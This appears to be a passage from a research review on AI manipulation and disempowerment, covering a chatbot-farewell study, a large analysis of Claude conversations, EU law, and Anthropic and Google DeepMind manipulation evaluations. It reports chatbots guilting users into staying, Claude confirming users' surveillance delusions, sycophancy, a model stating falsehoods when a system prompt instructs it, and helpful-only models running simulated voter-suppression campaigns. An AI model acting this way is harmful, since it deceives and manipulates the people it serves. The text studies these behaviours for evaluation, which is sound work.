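The paper's headline result is an increase in engagement of up to 14 times. That figure is large partly because people who received a neutral goodbye did almost nothing afterwards. The largest average increase in time was 82 seconds. The researchers also told participants to say goodbye, so the effect could be different for someone who really needs to sleep or work.

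Curiosity explained why people stayed when the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, and anger explained some of the extra messages. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a chatbot's manipulative farewell. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many answered politely, as they might to a person.

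Another 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said how they would react. The plea and the grabbed arm made them more likely to say they would stop using the app or warn others about it. The hint of "one more thing" had neither effect, although people still rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tracked usage, complaints and cancellations would therefore have little reason to drop the tactic that kept people longest. It would take a much longer study to find out whether months of such farewells make people lonelier or more dependent.

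### One and a half million conversations with Claude

Both the audit and the experiment used short conversations that researchers had set up. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied what real users and Anthropic's chatbot Claude said to each other, using 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, language models did the reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from none to severe on three kinds of risk:

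- **Reality distortion**: the user could come to hold false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms a delusion.
- **Value judgement distortion**: the user hands moral judgements to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion**: the user lets Claude make personal decisions or write personal messages.

The researchers call these risks "disempowerment potential". Severe cases were rare. The most common kind was severe reality distortion, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 cases. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and the risks were more common among vulnerable users.

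These are not rates of manipulation. Somebody who asks Claude to write a message to an ex-partner is delegating a personal decision, but Claude does not bypass their reasoning by writing it. In cases of reality distortion, Claude seldom invented facts and more often agreed emphatically with what the user already suspected. The user then built on that agreement. In one group of conversations, Claude answered "CONFIRMED" to people who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them.

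Some users showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, they appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, they had typically sent a message that Claude wrote and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. But false alarms could also inflate rates this low. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% by itself.

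The published checks do not establish how accurate the ratings were. More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a judge that rated every conversation mild would be within one level on all but the severe cases.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where users showed signs of having acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgement that was not theirs, often with regret.

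This pattern appeared across all topics, so it does not arise merely because people rate personal conversations more generously than programming help. But nobody showed the same users a more balanced reply to the same message, and they might have liked it even better.

Training on raw ratings like these could push a model towards telling people what they want to hear, as OpenAI suspects happened with GPT-4o. Anthropic's usual training signal appeared more neutral. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used a *preference model*, which predicts which answers people will prefer, to choose among them. Choosing from more answers did not much change the share of disempowering ones, even though the preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

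### What real conversations can and cannot show

Real conversations include people in crisis, whom researchers usually exclude from experiments, and decisions with real consequences, such as ending a marriage. They can also expose behaviour that few test designers would think to include. For example, the analysis of Claude found people who addressed it as "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

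But records of conversations cannot show what users would have done otherwise. If a man believes his neighbours are spying on him and confronts them after Claude agrees, he might have done the same without Claude, or after finding agreement on an internet forum. People who already hold such beliefs may be more likely to raise them with a chatbot, so comparing them with people who ask about recipes would not help.

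The same problem makes trends hard to interpret. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed. But the increase took several months, and in that time people may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable users may have started to leave ratings. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any one cause.

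A developer could get a proper comparison by improving its A/B tests. A company that expects a new version to be safer could release it to a random half of its users first and compare how often people in each half later express regret, distress or new false beliefs. This would not require giving anyone a version designed to mislead them, which would be wrong. OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update already had the two groups but did not measure an outcome that would have revealed the harm.

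### European law and the problem of proving harm

Outcomes also matter in law. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause bans exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same harm requirement.

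The harm requirement keeps the ban from covering every pushy advertisement, but it also makes compliance hard to test before release. Even a large experiment could miss a rare but serious harm. Suppose a manipulative habit doubles a user's yearly risk of a serious financial or medical harm, from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. An experiment would need about 235,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if ethics rules allowed it, the experiment would be more than 40 times the size of the Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants. Yet among 500 million users, the habit would cause 50,000 additional cases a year.

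The law is also difficult to apply to small harms that accumulate. Keeping someone in a chat for another 82 seconds is hardly significant harm. Doing it to a lonely teenager every night might be, but a regulator would have to show how the teenager was affected and that the chatbot was responsible.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, relies less on proof of past harm. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess the most serious risks of their most capable models, and harmful manipulation is one of four risks they must always consider. The Code describes this mainly as strategic attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Developers can test whether a model is able to do this before release, but the description does not fit an AI companion that makes one user feel guilty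 about logging off.

### Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists the Code among the rules that the company's compliance framework is meant to meet. The framework has two thresholds for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several skilled organizations or people. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

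To test for this, Anthropic has the model run a campaign lasting several weeks on a simulated set of social media platforms. The model can create accounts, publish posts and track how they perform, and it has to cope with obstacles such as account bans. In one scenario, it has to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. In the other, it has to find and inflame divisions in a society.

Anthropic runs these tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has reduced safety training, to find out what the model could do without refusals. The table gives the median score out of 32 over eight attempts at the hardest level.

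| Helpful-only version | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1's scores fall within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company classified the result as inconclusive. The model scored close to the test's maximum, so the test no longer separates models near the threshold. The targets were also users simulated by Claude, whereas Tier 2 depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model and keep their new beliefs.

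Both objections are sound, but they also mean that this test could never have shown that a model had reached Tier 2. It could only have ruled that out, with a very low score. Anthropic says it is developing a more realistic evaluation and strengthening its safeguards in the meantime. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports that the model's helpful-only version scored between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

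The fully trained models refused to run these campaigns. This suggests that Claude will refuse people who openly ask it for propaganda, but it does not show how Claude treats a user who asks for advice about a quarrel.

Other parts of the Mythos 5.1 card bear more directly on that question. Anthropic found that in conversations about eating disorders, the model was less likely to promise to always be available or to present itself as a confidant, which could reduce emotional reliance. But in tests of honesty under pressure, it was more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompt instructions to state falsehoods when the lies seemed likely to do little harm. A company that deploys the model could exploit that weakness without its customers seeing the instructions.

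### Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind tests its models for manipulation in experiments with human participants. According to *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company now bases its tests of new models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on the methods from the 10,101-person study. It has also released the materials so that others can repeat the experiments.

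Its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, now includes an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. The level is meant to identify models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, in ways that could lead to severe harm. King does not give a score at which a model would reach this level. Deriving one from the experiments would be difficult, because participants risked only small bonuses and the level concerns severe harm. The company is exploring how to study higher-stakes subjects ethically, such as deeply held personal beliefs, and plans to test AI agents, audio and video.

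Anthropic's scores measure how well a model runs a campaign against simulated people, while Google DeepMind's odds ratios measure how much a model with a hidden goal influences real people in one conversation. Both concern models told to manipulate. OpenAI's researchers have published scores for emotional reliance, which is closer to ordinary use, but those scores come from experiments on training methods, with simulated conversations.

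### An outside test that anyone can inspect

Developers choose which of their own results to publish, so independent tests are useful even when they are less elaborate. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes the benchmark's public website, where anyone can read the conversations behind a model's scores. Clinicians, teachers and other people with relevant experience can propose behaviours to test without knowing how to build a benchmark. The site also summarises each model's results in an "AI Nutrition Label" for parents, schools and others who would not read a technical report.

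The first release covers 809 kinds of behaviour and 48,540 simulated conversations. Models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests, more often than they avoided undesirable behaviour. The gap was widest for psychological effects, where models showed desirable behaviour in 68.8% of the relevant tests and avoided undesirable behaviour in 44.6%. A model could therefore encourage healthy ways of coping and still make the user more dependent on it.

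In emotional conversations, the models invited the user to keep talking 98.3% of the time. Evidently, companion apps are not the only systems that prolong conversations, although an invitation to continue can be ordinary politeness, without guilt or pressure. The models gave emotional support without encouraging dependence 20 percentage points less often with simulated teenagers than with adults.

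MIT Media Lab cautions that passing a test does not prove that users are better off. The benchmark also tests models without the memory, system prompts and other features of a finished product. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, an effect that a test without memory would not detect.
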